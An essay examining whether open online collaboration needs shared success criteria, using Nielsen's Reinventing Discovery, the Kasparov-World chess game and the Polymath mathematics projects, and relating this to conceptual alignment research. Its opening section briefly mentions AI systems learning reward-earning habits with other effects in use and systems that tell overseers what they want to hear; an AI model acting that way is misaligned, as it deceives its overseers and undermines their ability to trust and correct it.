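# Whether open online collaboration can work without agreed success criteria

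## The question and Michael Nielsen's answer to it

Open online collaboration is work that people do together in public on the internet, where anyone can read along and contribute. Its best-known success in research is the Polymath project. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help solve it in the comments. After 37 days and about 800 comments from 27 people, including a high-school teacher from Arizona, he was confident that they had solved it.

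Mathematicians have an advantage in open collaboration because they nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, so a stranger's comment can convince everybody who follows it. Many other people who think together in public have no such shared standard. It is an open question whether people who disagree about what their problem is, or about what would count as progress on it, can still build on each other's ideas as Gowers's readers did, and what they would have to settle first.

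The question matters for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers reward a program for outputs that look right instead of writing out the behaviour they want line by line, and the program may learn a habit that earns the reward in training but has other effects in use. Many alignment researchers study this experimentally, by training a model, changing something and measuring what happens.

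Others do conceptual alignment research, which relies mainly on argument, definition and thought experiment, with few experiments or proofs. A researcher might ask what it would mean for a program to have a goal, or how anyone could tell an honest system from one that tells its overseers what they want to hear, and then reason through imagined cases. Much of this work appears as posts and comments on public forums, so it superficially resembles Gowers's blog. But researchers often disagree about what the problem is, and a reader convinced by a post has no accepted way to show a sceptic that it made progress.

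People in the field often describe it as pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a stock of past achievements from which they learn which problems are worth attacking, what methods to use and what a solution looks like. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards, so rival schools compete and each author has to start again from the foundations. The term implies that a paradigm will eventually emerge, but that is a guess, since some subjects have gone on for centuries without one and show no sign of developing one.

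### What a group can agree on

Success criteria are the standards a group uses to decide whether a piece of work succeeds. They have three parts, which are easy to confuse because mathematicians usually have all three together.

Suppose the residents of an old apartment building set out to stop a leak. They need a problem statement, a description of the problem precise enough for them to know they are working on the same thing. Theirs could be "Water comes through the top-floor ceiling when it rains." They also need a final test, an accepted way to tell whether the finished job is right. In this case, the ceiling must stay dry through the next heavy storm. Because that storm may be weeks away and the roof has a thousand tiles, they also need a contribution test, an accepted way to tell whether a partial idea is worth keeping and building on. For example, a resident who suspects the joint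 around the chimney can run a hose over it while a neighbour watches the ceiling.

Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. If half the residents want to stop the drip and the other half want a new roof so that their flats will sell for more, they have no common problem statement, even with a good hose. In a dry summer, they have a final test but cannot run it. Without a hose, they will still know after the storm whether they succeeded, but until then they can't check their guesses, so the loudest resident will probably decide which tiles to remove.

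### The argument of *Reinventing Discovery*

In *Reinventing Discovery* (2012), the physicist and open-science campaigner Michael Nielsen argues that collaboration cannot grow large where people lack common standards for judging contributions. The book is mostly hopeful about what scientists could do online, but its fifth chapter describes this limit. He bases the argument on a claim about attention that he develops earlier in the book.

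Nielsen thinks the scarcest resource in creative work is the attention of the right expert at the right moment, because when people get stuck, it is usually on something someone else would find routine. For example, ASSET India, a charity that trains young people for technology jobs, needed a wireless router that would run reliably on solar power. It offered a $20,000 prize for a solution on InnoCentive, an online marketplace for scientific problems. The winner was a Texan software engineer and radio amateur who had been experimenting with solar panels to power his own equipment. Nielsen calls this kind of narrow, personal competence microexpertise. A large group has a great deal of it, but most of it goes unused because the people who have it do not know where it is wanted.

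Open collaboration lets people choose their own tasks as the work unfolds. The more people look at a problem, and the more their knowledge differs, the more likely it is that one of them will find it easy. One person's half-formed idea also prompts ideas from others. Nielsen compares this to a nuclear chain reaction: in a small group ideas peter out, but above a certain size each idea prompts more than one further idea on average, and the conversation keeps going. However, a bigger group also writes more than anyone can read, so someone has to sort the contributions.

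Sorting ideas is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than having them oneself. The book illustrates this with a puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes, each lying on two adjacent squares, so that only the bottom-left and top-right corner squares stay bare. Most people can try for a long time without success. The task is impossible because every domino covers one black square and one white square, while the two bare corners are both black, which leaves 30 black squares and 32 white ones to cover. Few people find this proof quickly, but nearly everyone accepts it on hearing it. When insights are this much easier to recognise than to have, a group can benefit from any member's best insight.

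The others must also agree that it is an insight. In the domino example they do, because they all share the little reasoning it requires. Nielsen calls this a shared praxis, meaning the body of knowledge, techniques and standards that lets a group recognise a good contribution and agree on it. Members of a group with a shared praxis can settle a dispute by pointing to a mistake. Without one, some disputes never end, people take sides, and the group splits into factions too small to benefit from numbers. Good procedures can fix many other problems in group work, such as groupthink or trolling, but in Nielsen's view they cannot fix the lack of a shared praxis.

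Nielsen restricts the claim to work that passes through several stages, such as developing a proof or a theory, which can't be done by averaging people's guesses. Averaging did work when the scientist Francis Galton watched a crowd guess the weight of an ox at a country fair in 1906. The average guess came within a pound of the truth, and nobody in the crowd had to judge anybody else's reasoning.

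### A chess game, a programming contest and a student election

The longest example in Nielsen's *Reinventing Discovery* is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team, whose members voted on each move. Thomas Vogt (2012), reviewing the book for *Physics Today*, puts the team at about 50,000 people from 75 countries. Kasparov had expected to finish in under 40 moves but needed 62, and Nielsen thinks the team played far better than any of its members could have alone.

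Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, the US women's champion and one of the team's four advisers. Her rating was around 2,400 and Kasparov's was 2,851, a gap about as wide as the one between her and a good club player. Yet she suggested the team's tenth move, which Kasparov called an important contribution to chess. She had happened to look at that line with her trainers a month earlier. The team followed her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50. She and Smart Chess, the company that managed her, kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and countermoves with the best arguments for and against each line. The arguments came from her own analysis, grandmasters and anonymous posters on the game's forum. Contributors could see what others had already examined and avoid repeating it. The 26th move, one of Krush's three favourites, came from a forum member called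 Yasha, a serious but not outstanding junior player.

This fits the argument well. Strong chess players share a large body of knowledge, though they dispute particular analyses more than mathematicians dispute proofs, and Krush could recognise play at Kasparov's level without being able to produce it reliably. But shared knowledge was not enough. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov also played the World, in a game with no forum, no official advisers and ten minutes for each vote, and he won in 32 moves. His opponents knew chess too, but they had no way to find out which of them had noticed something useful. The comparison is loose, since the champion and the crowd were both different, but it suggests that the forum, the advisers and the extra time for analysis helped the World a lot against Kasparov.

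Even in 1999, Krush and her few colleagues could not keep up with thousands of contributors. At move 51 of the match against Kasparov, a participant who claimed to have stuffed the online ballot had his preferred move win the vote against Krush's advice. Kasparov won eleven moves later. Years afterwards, a chess master who had been heavily involved called the match a perfect example of how a community should not solve a problem.

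MathWorks, the company behind the programming language MATLAB, ran contests in which a computer judged the entries. One contest asked for a program that would choose songs from a collection to fill as much of a compact disc as possible. The organisers' machine immediately ran each entry on secret test collections and scored it for speed and unused space. Competitors could read each other's code, copy the leading program, change it and submit it as their own. The most common kind of entry changed a single line. Good early programs left six minutes of the disc empty. The winner ran about as fast and left 20 seconds empty, and it contained work by at least nine people over dozens of entries.

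More than 100 people took part, too many for them to follow a discussion on that scale. They didn't need to, because when somebody's score jumped, they could look at what that person had changed. Gowers's readers, by contrast, could take hours or days to work out which comments were worth following up. Nielsen admits that because everyone saw the same score, everyone crowded around the same leader and might neglect other approaches. The score also depended on the organisers choosing a problem where a number could represent everything they wanted, so that nobody had to judge whether the discs were worth listening to.

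He contrasts these successes with an experiment from social psychology. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked students at Miami University to choose among three invented candidates for president of the student government. They had surveyed students about the traits they liked, and they wrote the profiles so that one candidate, whom Nielsen calls Best, was clearly the most attractive. In the first version, everyone read complete profiles. Best was preferred by 67 per cent before discussion and by 85 per cent after they talked in groups of four.

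In the second version, each student read incomplete profiles. Stasser and Titus removed some of Best's good points and some of one rival's bad points, so that the rival looked better in any single set of profiles. But they removed different points for different students, so each group of four still had all the facts between them and would have seen that Best was the better candidate if they had pooled what they knew. The students also knew that the others might have read different things. Before the discussion, 61 per cent preferred the rival and 25 per cent preferred Best. Afterwards, support for the rival had risen to 75 per cent and support for Best had fallen to 20 per cent. Researchers who recorded such discussions for a follow-up in 1989 found that groups spent most of their time on facts that several members already knew and passed quickly over anything that only one member had read.

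The experiment is weaker evidence for shared praxis than its place in the chapter suggests. Students in the two versions presumably had much the same tastes in candidates, and discussion brought those with complete profiles closer together. The versions differed in who knew what. Nielsen half concedes this by calling the result partly a failure of process. He is sure that groups would do much better if they began by pooling their facts, although he knew of nobody who had tried it. He adds that some disagreements would survive, because a student who loves parties and one who objects to drinking on religious grounds want different things from a president. That is no doubt true, but it doesn't explain why support for Best fell from 25 per cent to 20.

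A 1996 follow-up supports the same conclusion. Teams in a teaching hospital, each made up of a resident, an intern and a student, had to reach a diagnosis after each member had watched a different part of an interview with a patient. Medical people agree on standards of diagnosis about as firmly as any profession agrees on anything. The teams still paid much more attention to what only the resident had seen than to what only the intern or the student had seen. Shared standards do not by themselves ensure that a group discusses the right facts, and a group whose members agree on everything that matters can still fail because it lacks a good procedure.

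### Fields where agreement runs out

The other half of Nielsen's case concerns fields that lack a shared praxis. When Lindsey Gilbert of *Boston Review* asked him whether collective intelligence might transform politics, he used the drinking age as an example. People can pool facts about it. But someone who objects to all drinking on religious grounds and someone who would lower the age to seventeen will not agree on which remark has advanced the discussion, so the discussion splits according to their values.

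In the arts, rival traditions have their own standards, and lovers of Bach and lovers of the Beatles have no common standard to appeal to. Literary critics do not expect to arrive at the correct understanding of Shakespeare, and they welcome a new reading because it differs from the old ones. Nielsen places economics near the border, because nearly all economists accept some powerful methods but they do not agree on several of the most basic questions.

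These examples are sketches, and apart from the student election, the chapter describes no group that tried to collaborate in such a field and broke up for the reason he gives. He was also less categorical about art in conversation than in print. He told Gilbert that experiments in collective drawing had mostly not worked very well, but that perhaps people had not found the right pattern yet. He also mentioned, with some pleasure, online choirs for which hundreds of singers each send in a clip. If the right pattern would fix collective art, the obstacle is a lack of method, and the line between fields that can and cannot use collective intelligence is less fixed than the chapter presents it.

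Nielsen's most useful example comes, surprisingly, from physics. Physicists want a quantum theory of gravity, which would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. String theory, one approach, rose to prominence in the 1980s and came to dominate the work. Far fewer physicists pursued other approaches, though scientists as eminent as Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose thought these deserved the effort. Some prominent string theorists dismissed the dissenters as misguided or even as fools. Nielsen traces the quarrel to the lack of experiments. The effects are so remote that nobody yet knows how to test them, and without tests the choice of starting assumptions becomes partly a matter of taste. Large groups can then work together only within one camp, and they have to guard even that work against disruption by their rivals.

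The physicists in this dispute have much the same training and use much of the same mathematics, so they hardly lack knowledge and techniques in common. What they lack is more specific. It helps to sort the examples by the three parts of success criteria:

| Case | Problem statement | Final test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks contest | Fill the disc, and do it fast | The score | The same score, at once |
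| Kasparov against the World | Beat Kasparov | The result of the game | The judgement of strong players, above all Krush |
| Quantum gravity | Unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity | Experiment, which nobody yet knows how to do | Accepted only within each camp |
| The drinking age | In dispute, since people want different things from the law | None that all sides accept | Facts can be checked, but not their weight |

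"No shared praxis" describes both of the last two rows, but they need quite different remedies. A feasible experiment would probably end much of the argument about quantum gravity, but no experiment would reconcile the two people who disagree about drinking, because they are trying to find out different things. Conceptual alignment research resembles the physics in some respects, since trained people argue from different assumptions about things they cannot yet observe. Where researchers disagree about what the problem is, the field also has the same difficulty as the disagreement about drinking.

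### Where a shared praxis comes from

A field that lacks common standards may still acquire them. Nielsen regards the method of scientific discovery as the greatest legacy of Galileo, Newton and their contemporaries. He says that even a tiny advance took extraordinary genius around 1600, but that any competent investigator could expect to make one by 1700. He describes this there as a change in method, not as the creation of a shared praxis. But if he is right that common standards of evidence and reasoning hold scientists together today, somebody had to work those standards out, and the seventeenth century is the natural place to look. He also writes that some fields are still proto-sciences, where shared knowledge and techniques are only beginning to emerge, which assumes that a field can develop them.

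The MathWorks contest is an example on a much smaller scale. Nielsen writes that the score "implicitly defined a shared praxis", meaning that everyone accepted a better score as progress. The organisers had set this standard before the first entry came in.

A group can therefore get a shared standard in at least two ways. Scientists developed theirs over generations, and they could test their disagreements by experiment. The contest had its standard from the first day, because the organisers had the authority to define winning and the competitors had no reason to object. Neither precedent quite fits people on a public forum who have no experiments to run and no organiser to set the standard. These two cases don't show whether such people can reach a common standard through argument.

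### How to tell who has one

The idea is weak on how to tell whether a group has a shared praxis. The chapter's main evidence that mathematicians have one is that Gowers's participants quickly agreed on which arguments were right and which ideas were promising, but that quick agreement is also what the praxis is supposed to explain. Nielsen treats shared praxis as a matter of degree, strong in mathematics, weaker in chess and weaker still in economics, and gives no scale for measuring it. The World Team did well with a praxis of middling strength. If it had collapsed by move 20, the theory would have allowed one to attribute the failure to the weakness of the praxis in chess.

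Nielsen does have another kind of evidence, from long before online collaboration. In 1905 Albert Einstein was a 26-year-old clerk in the Swiss patent office, yet leading physicists soon accepted his theory of special relativity because of his arguments. (Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had reached similar conclusions at about the same time, which helped, as Nielsen acknowledges in an endnote.) When Linus Pauling, then the world's foremost chemist, proposed a structure for DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick saw that he had made an elementary mistake, and other chemists could see it too. In both cases, the better argument prevailed despite the other side's greater reputation. An observer can look for a history of disputes settled this way in any field, without waiting to see how a collaboration turns out.

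One could also measure a field's agreement in advance by giving a dozen of its members the same ten half-finished ideas, keeping them apart, and asking each which ideas deserve more work. If the ratings agree far better than chance, the group has a contribution test, even if nobody can put it into words. This measurement would make the theory easier to test, because a group that built something together despite scattered ratings would count against it. Without it, the theory is safest in extreme cases, such as proofs at one end and Bach at the other, and offers little guidance on the fields in between, where most of the doubtful cases lie.

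Michael Gilding (2012), in *A networker's manifesto for open research*, used Nielsen's idea of shared praxis to criticise Nielsen's own book. The second half of *Reinventing Discovery* calls for new scientific institutions, but people who study institutions have no shared praxis. Gilding found Nielsen less authoritative there than on the physical sciences and thought he had fudged the point. Nielsen also hopes that better collaboration will help with problems such as HIV and climate change. Gilding wrote that parts of those problems have a shared praxis, while other parts involve ethics, politics and power. Strangers may therefore be able to work together on some parts of a problem but not others, so a verdict on a whole field may be too coarse to be useful.

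### Incentives as a rival explanation

Some open projects failed in communities that had no trouble agreeing on standards. In 2005 John Stockton, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, launched the Qwiki, a wiki for researchers in quantum computing. He wanted it to become a constantly updated reference to the whole field, and perhaps eventually a place to do research. Nielsen attended the workshop where Stockton introduced it and heard much enthusiasm, but the enthusiasts waited for others to write the pages. Many were happy to spend an hour or two on the page about themselves, but few would spend even ten minutes on other pages. Six years later, nearly all the scientific content had come from Stockton, his laboratory colleagues and his successor as maintainer, and spammers were adding links to dubious products.

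The journal *Nature* had a similar experience in 2006, when it let scientists comment openly on papers submitted to it. The trial drew many readers, but just over half of the participating authors received comments, typically very few, and most comments had little technical substance. Physicists had already tried such sites. Quick Reviews opened in 1997 and closed the next year for lack of use, and a later site, Science Advisor, had more members than reviews when Nielsen checked. He notes with some exasperation that Amazon's customers had written more reviews of Pokémon products than scientists had on all these sites together.

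Nielsen's explanation is about career incentives, not standards. American universities were awarding about 1,300 physics doctorates a year, and about 300 faculty positions opened up. Hiring committees count papers and grants. Working on a wiki page takes time away from writing papers and may help a competitor, and a scientist who criticises somebody's work in public may be criticising the anonymous referee of their own next submission. On this account, Gowers's project did better because it was heading for an ordinary mathematical paper. Even its accompanying wiki, which Nielsen set up, flourished because it helped produce that paper.

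Genetics offers something close to a controlled comparison. Biologists had long used GenBank, a public database of genetic information, but were slow to contribute to it. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, leading researchers agreed that everyone should share human genetic data immediately, and they persuaded several major funding agencies to make this a condition of grants for work on the human genome. Sharing became the norm. Influenza researchers still had no worldwide agreement in 2010, and much of their data remained unshared. Biologists presumably judged gene sequences by the same standards in both fields, before and after 1996. The grant condition gave those working on the human genome a stronger incentive to share. The comparison shows how much a change of incentives can achieve by itself, though it applies only partly to reasoning together, which is much harder than depositing a sequence.

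Vogt thought Nielsen had still not taken the matter seriously enough. Tenure, promotion and grants all require somebody to say who contributed what. That is hard when a collaboration consists of thousands of tiny contributions, and Vogt expected large collectives to leave the individual scientist more alienated than before.

Nielsen treats standards and incentives as separate conditions, and a project can fail for lack of either. Failures like the Qwiki therefore do not refute him, but they do weaken the inference from the successes he cites, because each of those met both conditions. The MathWorks competitors all accepted the same score, and that score also decided whose names topped a public table. Nobody can tell from such a case how much of the result came from the agreement and how much from the wish to win.

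Separating the effect of motive from that of agreed standards requires a case where people are eager to contribute but have no agreed standards. Political argument online comes close. People join in without being paid, yet they do not build on one another's points as the programmers did, which is some evidence for Nielsen's theory. The string theory dispute is weaker evidence, because physicists in rival camps also compete for the same posts and grants and would have had reason to keep apart even if they had agreed on a test. Conceptual alignment research may be a better case than either. Many researchers in the field write long public posts that no hiring committee requires, and other people answer at length. If they still fail to build on each other's work, a lack of motive is unlikely to be the whole reason.

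## The Polymath projects and their machine-checked successors

Mathematicians who collaborate online have a mixed record, even though they agree from the start on what counts as a correct proof. Alignment researchers often lack such agreement about their own answers. Gowers's first project, Polymath1, reached its goal within weeks. *Ten Years of Polymath* (Kalai, 2019), a post on the projects' common blog, reports that fifteen other formal projects followed in the next ten years. Most of those fifteen never led to a published paper.

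### A theorem about noughts and crosses

Gowers proposed his experiment on 27 January 2009, a day after Nielsen posted a talk on doing science online. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, reads the proposal as a test of Nielsen's prediction that the internet would let scientists collaborate on a much larger scale. Mathematicians had already divided some very large jobs among themselves, such as the classification of the finite simple groups. In *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers asked about problems that do not split naturally into a vast number of subtasks.

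He chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which can be pictured as a game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in which a single player marks squares and tries not to complete a line. On the usual nine-square board, the player can mark six squares by leaving a diagonal blank. A seventh mark would leave only two blank squares, too few to block all three rows, so at least one row would be complete. The player can therefore fill at most two thirds of the board.

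The board can have more dimensions. In three, it is a cube of 27 cells. In four or more, its cells can still be listed by their coordinates, though nobody can draw it. The theorem counts only some diagonals as lines, including just one of the two on the flat board, which makes lines easier to avoid and the theorem harder to prove. Without completing a line, the player can mark up to 18 of 27 cells in three dimensions, 52 of 81 in four and 450 of 729 in six, or about 62 per cent. According to the theorem, this share falls towards zero as dimensions are added. Even a player who marks only one cell in a hundred, however carefully chosen, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions.

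Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, but the proof was difficult and relied on ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof, one that works by counting and rearranging, for boards three cells wide. Failing that, he wanted an explanation of why the approach was unlikely to work.

This problem statement was precise by most standards, and anyone trained in the field could check the logic of a new proof. But whether the proof was really simpler, or only the old argument in a different form, was partly a matter of taste, as was the decision to work on the problem at all. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who became the other leading participant, explained his decision in a remark reprinted in Healthy Algorithms' *Gowers's Polymath Experiment* (2009). He wrote that experts found the theorem interesting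 partly because it implies several deep results. One is Szemerédi's theorem, about evenly spaced patterns in sets of whole numbers, which he had used in his own work on primes.

### The rules and the 37 days

Gowers drew up twelve ground rules and, after several days of comments from Tao, Nielsen and others, settled on fifteen. He asked people to write short comments that each expressed one idea, even an undeveloped one, as clearly as they could, and to put off technical work until it was clearly necessary. His rule of thumb, according to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, was to avoid any comment that required thinking with paper at hand.

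Gowers wanted to stop people from doing a lot of work in private, since the point was for everyone to display their thinking. Participants did not follow this rule strictly, and Barany calls it more of a guiding principle, but it still changed what people posted. Mathematicians normally remove the false starts before publishing an argument, so readers see a finished product and have little to add. In Polymath1, someone who had half an idea and did not know how to finish it could post it for others to use. Gowers told Browne, in *A puzzle went unsolved for 80 years*, that there would be little danger of being scooped when working in the open, because anyone could see where an idea had come from.

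The discussion opened on 1 February, and participants wrote nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments in the first week. Readers could watch very good mathematicians follow up small leads, make mistakes and drop one approach after another. Gowers ran the main search for a proof, while Tao hosted a parallel discussion on his own blog about how many cells one can mark on small boards. *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011) describes how one of them summarised the thread after every hundred comments or so and turned its loose ideas into precise mathematical statements. A wiki held the background material so that newcomers did not have to read everything.

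Jason Dyer, the high-school teacher from Arizona, could not follow all of the advanced arguments. He worked on Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about how many coins one must remove from a triangular arrangement before no equilateral triangle remains. Nobody had explored it seriously before. It was not related to the theorem in the way he and others had suspected, but Aron reports that Dyer's work on it contributed significantly to the final proof. A correctness check would have accepted his results, but it could not have shown in February whether the puzzle was a sensible use of the project's time.

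Once a promising approach emerged, the group shrank to a handful of people. On 10 March Gowers announced that they had probably solved the problem, and they had done more than he had asked. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* describes how the argument for boards three cells wide extended to boards of any width, which gave a simple proof of the full theorem and a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* explains that writing up the proof was slow because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. The participants published under the collective name D.H.J. Polymath.

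### How many people took part

Nielsen's figures of 27 people and about 800 comments come from the article he and Gowers wrote for *Nature* in October 2009. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reproduced the passage, which puts the comments at 170,000 words in total. Three other published counts are higher. Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, made one for *The Polymath Project* (2011), the first detailed analysis of the archive. The other two are in HLFF's *Doing maths on the internet* and polysoph's *an analysis of polymath 1*, a blogger's study of the comment threads.

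| Count | People | Comments | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers and Nielsen | 27 | About 800 | Substantive comments in the 37 days to 10 March |
| Nielsen in late March 2009, quoted by Barany | 23 with notable contributions | More than 1,000 | Mathematical comments up to that date |
| Cranshaw and Kittur, as Aron reports them | 39 | 1,228 | The comments they mapped as a network |
| HLFF | Over 40 | Not given | More than three months of discussion |
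| polysoph | 133 | Over 1,270 | 112 days of discussion |

These figures are compatible. Discussion continued well after 10 March, which accounts for much of the difference in the number of comments. The number of people depends mainly on whether one counts everyone who posted, even if only to ask about the rules or offer encouragement, or only those who contributed mathematics.

Counting only the people who did most of the work gives a smaller number than any in the table. Scientific American credits six professional mathematicians with most of it, and Gowers observed that the contributors had settled down to a handful, all of whom he knew personally. Polymath1 was open to strangers and some of them helped, but the main contributors had similar training and already knew and trusted one another. They shared much more than a way of checking proofs, so the project is weaker evidence about what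 strangers can do together than its fame suggests.

### Who mattered, and who decided

Aron describes how Cranshaw and Kittur traced the relationships between comments and ranked the comments by importance to the final proof. Gowers and Tao wrote the most and were among the most highly rated. People who made only a few comments also had a large effect, and a commenter's academic seniority did not determine how much their comments mattered. Cranshaw and Kittur also considered Gowers and Tao's leadership essential. Both hold the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Cranshaw thought graduate students joined partly for the chance to work with them. Tao disagreed that a project needs a leading mathematician. He thought it needed someone willing to spend a fair amount of time and energy organising the discussion and keeping it coherent.

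A single successful project cannot settle that disagreement, because Gowers and Tao supplied both fame and labour. Cranshaw and Kittur's ranking of comments is also limited, because they made it after the proof was finished. They could measure which comments had mattered, but not which had looked promising at the time.

*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) examined five projects, with between 57 and 199 contributors and between 545 and 3,363 posts each. In four of them, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active fifth wrote that share. The busiest contributors replied to one another more often than chance would predict, and so did the occasional ones. The number of posts also grew faster than the number of contributors, which the researchers interpret as a sign that occasional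 visitors made the core contributors more productive. Lively discussions could equally have attracted more visitors.

They also tried to locate new ideas. They compiled a dictionary of 25,035 mathematical terms and compared posts by the terms they shared. If one post mentions primes, gaps and sieves and another mentions primes, gaps and sequences, they share two of four terms, so their similarity is one half. A post scored as innovative if it differed from what came shortly before it and resembled what came afterwards. The score was the post's average similarity to later posts multiplied by the negative logarithm of its average similarity to earlier ones, with more distant earlier posts counting for less. No rule predicted who would score highly, and sometimes a single post by an occasional participant changed the direction of the discussion.

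The measure captures influence on vocabulary, which is not the same as mathematical value. A post that introduced a tempting but mistaken idea would score very well if everyone discussed it for a week. The researchers also studied only projects that had led to a publication, so they could not tell whether failed projects had fewer influential posts or made less use of them.

*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, makes a better comparison, between the Polymath projects and the "mini-polymaths" that Tao organised. In the mini-polymaths, people used the same methods on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These questions are hard, but participants know that a solution exists and that a bright teenager could find it. Dozens of people took part in both kinds of project, so the subject and membership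 stayed roughly constant while the difficulty changed.

A few people dominated the research projects more than they did the Olympiad ones. A program could tell research comments from Olympiad comments with close to 90 per cent accuracy, even when the researchers matched the comments by author and approximate length and withheld words that revealed the topic. Research comments were more polite and, surprisingly for an open-ended discussion, stayed closer to the wording of the original problem. The researchers cautioned that Gowers's rules encouraged rapid short posts, which may not be how people naturally do research.

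### Judging ideas before there is a proof

A finished proof can convince a sceptic, but while participants are still searching for one, they have to decide which of several unproved suggestions are worth pursuing next. Knowing whether a remark is correct is of limited help, because most correct remarks about a problem lead nowhere, and a false one may contain the right idea.

To test how easily good ideas could be recognized, Kloumann and colleagues checked whether programs and graduate students in applied mathematics could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The programs did significantly better than the baselines, but the task was much harder than telling research comments from Olympiad ones. The students did about as well as the best programs. The text of a comment was a better guide than the reactions to it, and Kloumann and colleagues suggest this could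 mean that commenters have some sense of how important their comments are.

The students were probably not specialists in these problems, so their difficulty does not show that specialists would have struggled. If anything, it suggests that recognizing which comment is a turning point takes more specialized experience than general mathematical training provides, though that training is enough to check the final argument, at least with effort.

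In Polymath1 that experience came largely from Gowers and Tao. At the outset, commenters worried about finding the productive ideas among so many posts. Barany concludes that Gowers and Tao largely solved this problem by taking part constantly and saying what they thought of each idea, and that their assessments shaped the research particularly strongly. Without them, he thinks, participants would have had to rely more on the wiki to draw attention to good suggestions. He also notes that the blog favoured ideas that someone could explain passably in a comment, and that others risked faltering because contributors could not communicate or grasp them well enough.

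The test of a contribution in Polymath1 was therefore expert taste, which the other participants accepted because of who the experts were and because the results kept confirming their judgment. In Nielsen's terms, this taste was part of the shared praxis, but some participants had much more of it than others. This qualifies the finding that academic rank did not determine the importance of a comment. Dyer's posts could influence the proof both because they were useful and because people with more standing took them up.

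Participants had much less trouble agreeing on procedure, even though they started with very little. Gowers numbered the comments for reference. After a poll and a debate across at least three blog posts, he divided the discussion among several threads, and he and Tao gave each thread its own block of a hundred numbers to prevent duplicates. Another poll, at around comment 800, led Gowers to let people reply directly beneath a comment. The blogging software also caused minor irritations, such as turning a 48 followed by a bracket into a smiling face with sunglasses. Barany took his title from a remark of Gowers's about being free to make up conventions, but he thinks it only partly true, because the software limited what participants could do. Within those limits, a group that agreed about the mathematics negotiated its working rules as it went along.

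### The later projects

After Polymath1, Gowers posted a list of nine possible successors, four of which later became projects. The polymath blog's *polymath projects 2021* (2021) describes how readers voted in several polls, which led to the choice of the Erdős discrepancy problem for Polymath5. The problem concerns infinite lists of +1s and −1s. You can add up the terms of such a list, or every second term, or every third, and so on, stopping at any point. In the 1930s, Paul Erdős conjectured that no list keeps all of these totals within a fixed limit. For example, alternating +1 and −1 keeps the ordinary total at 0 or 1, but every second term is −1, so the total of those terms falls without limit.

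Polymath5 began in 2010 and had petered out by 2012. Browne reports that in September 2015 Tao posted a proof that combined his own work with arguments from the project. The participants had shown that it was essentially enough to handle lists with a special multiplicative structure, and Tao found a way to handle those. The project had failed to solve its problem, but Tao could still use its partial results three years after it petered out because they had been proved. A later reader could check a lemma from 2010 without finding its author or sharing the author's hopes for it. In a field without a test like proof, anyone returning to an abandoned discussion has to decide all over again whether any of it was right.

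Participants in Polymath4 wanted a fast way to find large primes without relying on chance. Computers usually find them by testing random numbers. The known methods that avoid chance take roughly as many steps as the square root of the number involved, which for a hundred-digit number is about a 1 followed by fifty zeros. Tao reported on the polymath blog that the individual parts of one promising approach took fewer steps than that, but the participants had not been able to achieve this for the whole method. They still published a paper on what they had found.

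Polymath8 did much better. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and the project set out to reduce that number. The participants first refined Zhang's techniques to reach 4,680, then combined his methods with new ones by James Maynard to reach 246, according to ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019). This problem had a kind of contribution test that most research lacks. Someone who found a small saving could see how far it lowered the bound, much as the MATLAB competitors could see their scores, though other participants still had to check the argument. The project also did not need a complete answer, since every reduction was a result in itself.

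Participants in Polymath12 worked on Rota's basis conjecture. Suppose there are five sets of five arrows in five-dimensional space, and no arrow is a combination of the others in its set. The conjecture is that one can write the sets as the rows of a five-by-five grid, choosing the order within each row, so that no arrow is a combination of the others in its column. The same should hold for any other number in place of five. After the project's second post had received nearly a hundred comments, the organiser wrote on the polymath blog that the project had lost momentum, perhaps because the main participants, including himself, had other priorities. He did not think they were stuck, and he listed the leads he found most promising. Participants had also partly answered a variant of the question.

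Even the number of successes is uncertain. Browne counts three projects with published papers out of sixteen, while Gargiulo and colleagues count six. Gargiulo's list includes Polymath5, whose problem Tao solved in his own paper, so a project can count as published without the group having solved its problem.

All these projects had a problem statement and a final test that nobody disputed. The stalled projects show that these are not enough for success. They do not show that the collaborations worked badly, because the problems were extremely hard and most mathematicians who try such problems alone also fail. Nobody has a comparison group of equally hard problems that equally good people attacked in private. The participants in Polymath5 and Polymath12 drifted away rather than falling out over what counted as progress. This fits Barany's early observation that Polymath projects succeeded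 or failed according to whether organisers and contributors kept taking part.

### Why there were not more of them

Gowers had expected the method to have a future. He compared ordinary research to pushing a car and Polymath1 to driving one. He later gave Browne several reasons why so few projects had followed. Universities do not really reward a small contribution to a project with many authors, and a project takes a great deal of time. It also usually needs a host with a high profile on social media, because it is hard to persuade others to join, and this limits how many projects there can be.

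Gowers, who invented the Polymath method, met the problem of credit again when he had funding for his own research group. He explains in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* that collaborating openly in the Polymath style would have made it difficult to ensure that his doctoral students had work they could call their own for their theses. He therefore worked mostly with a closed group.

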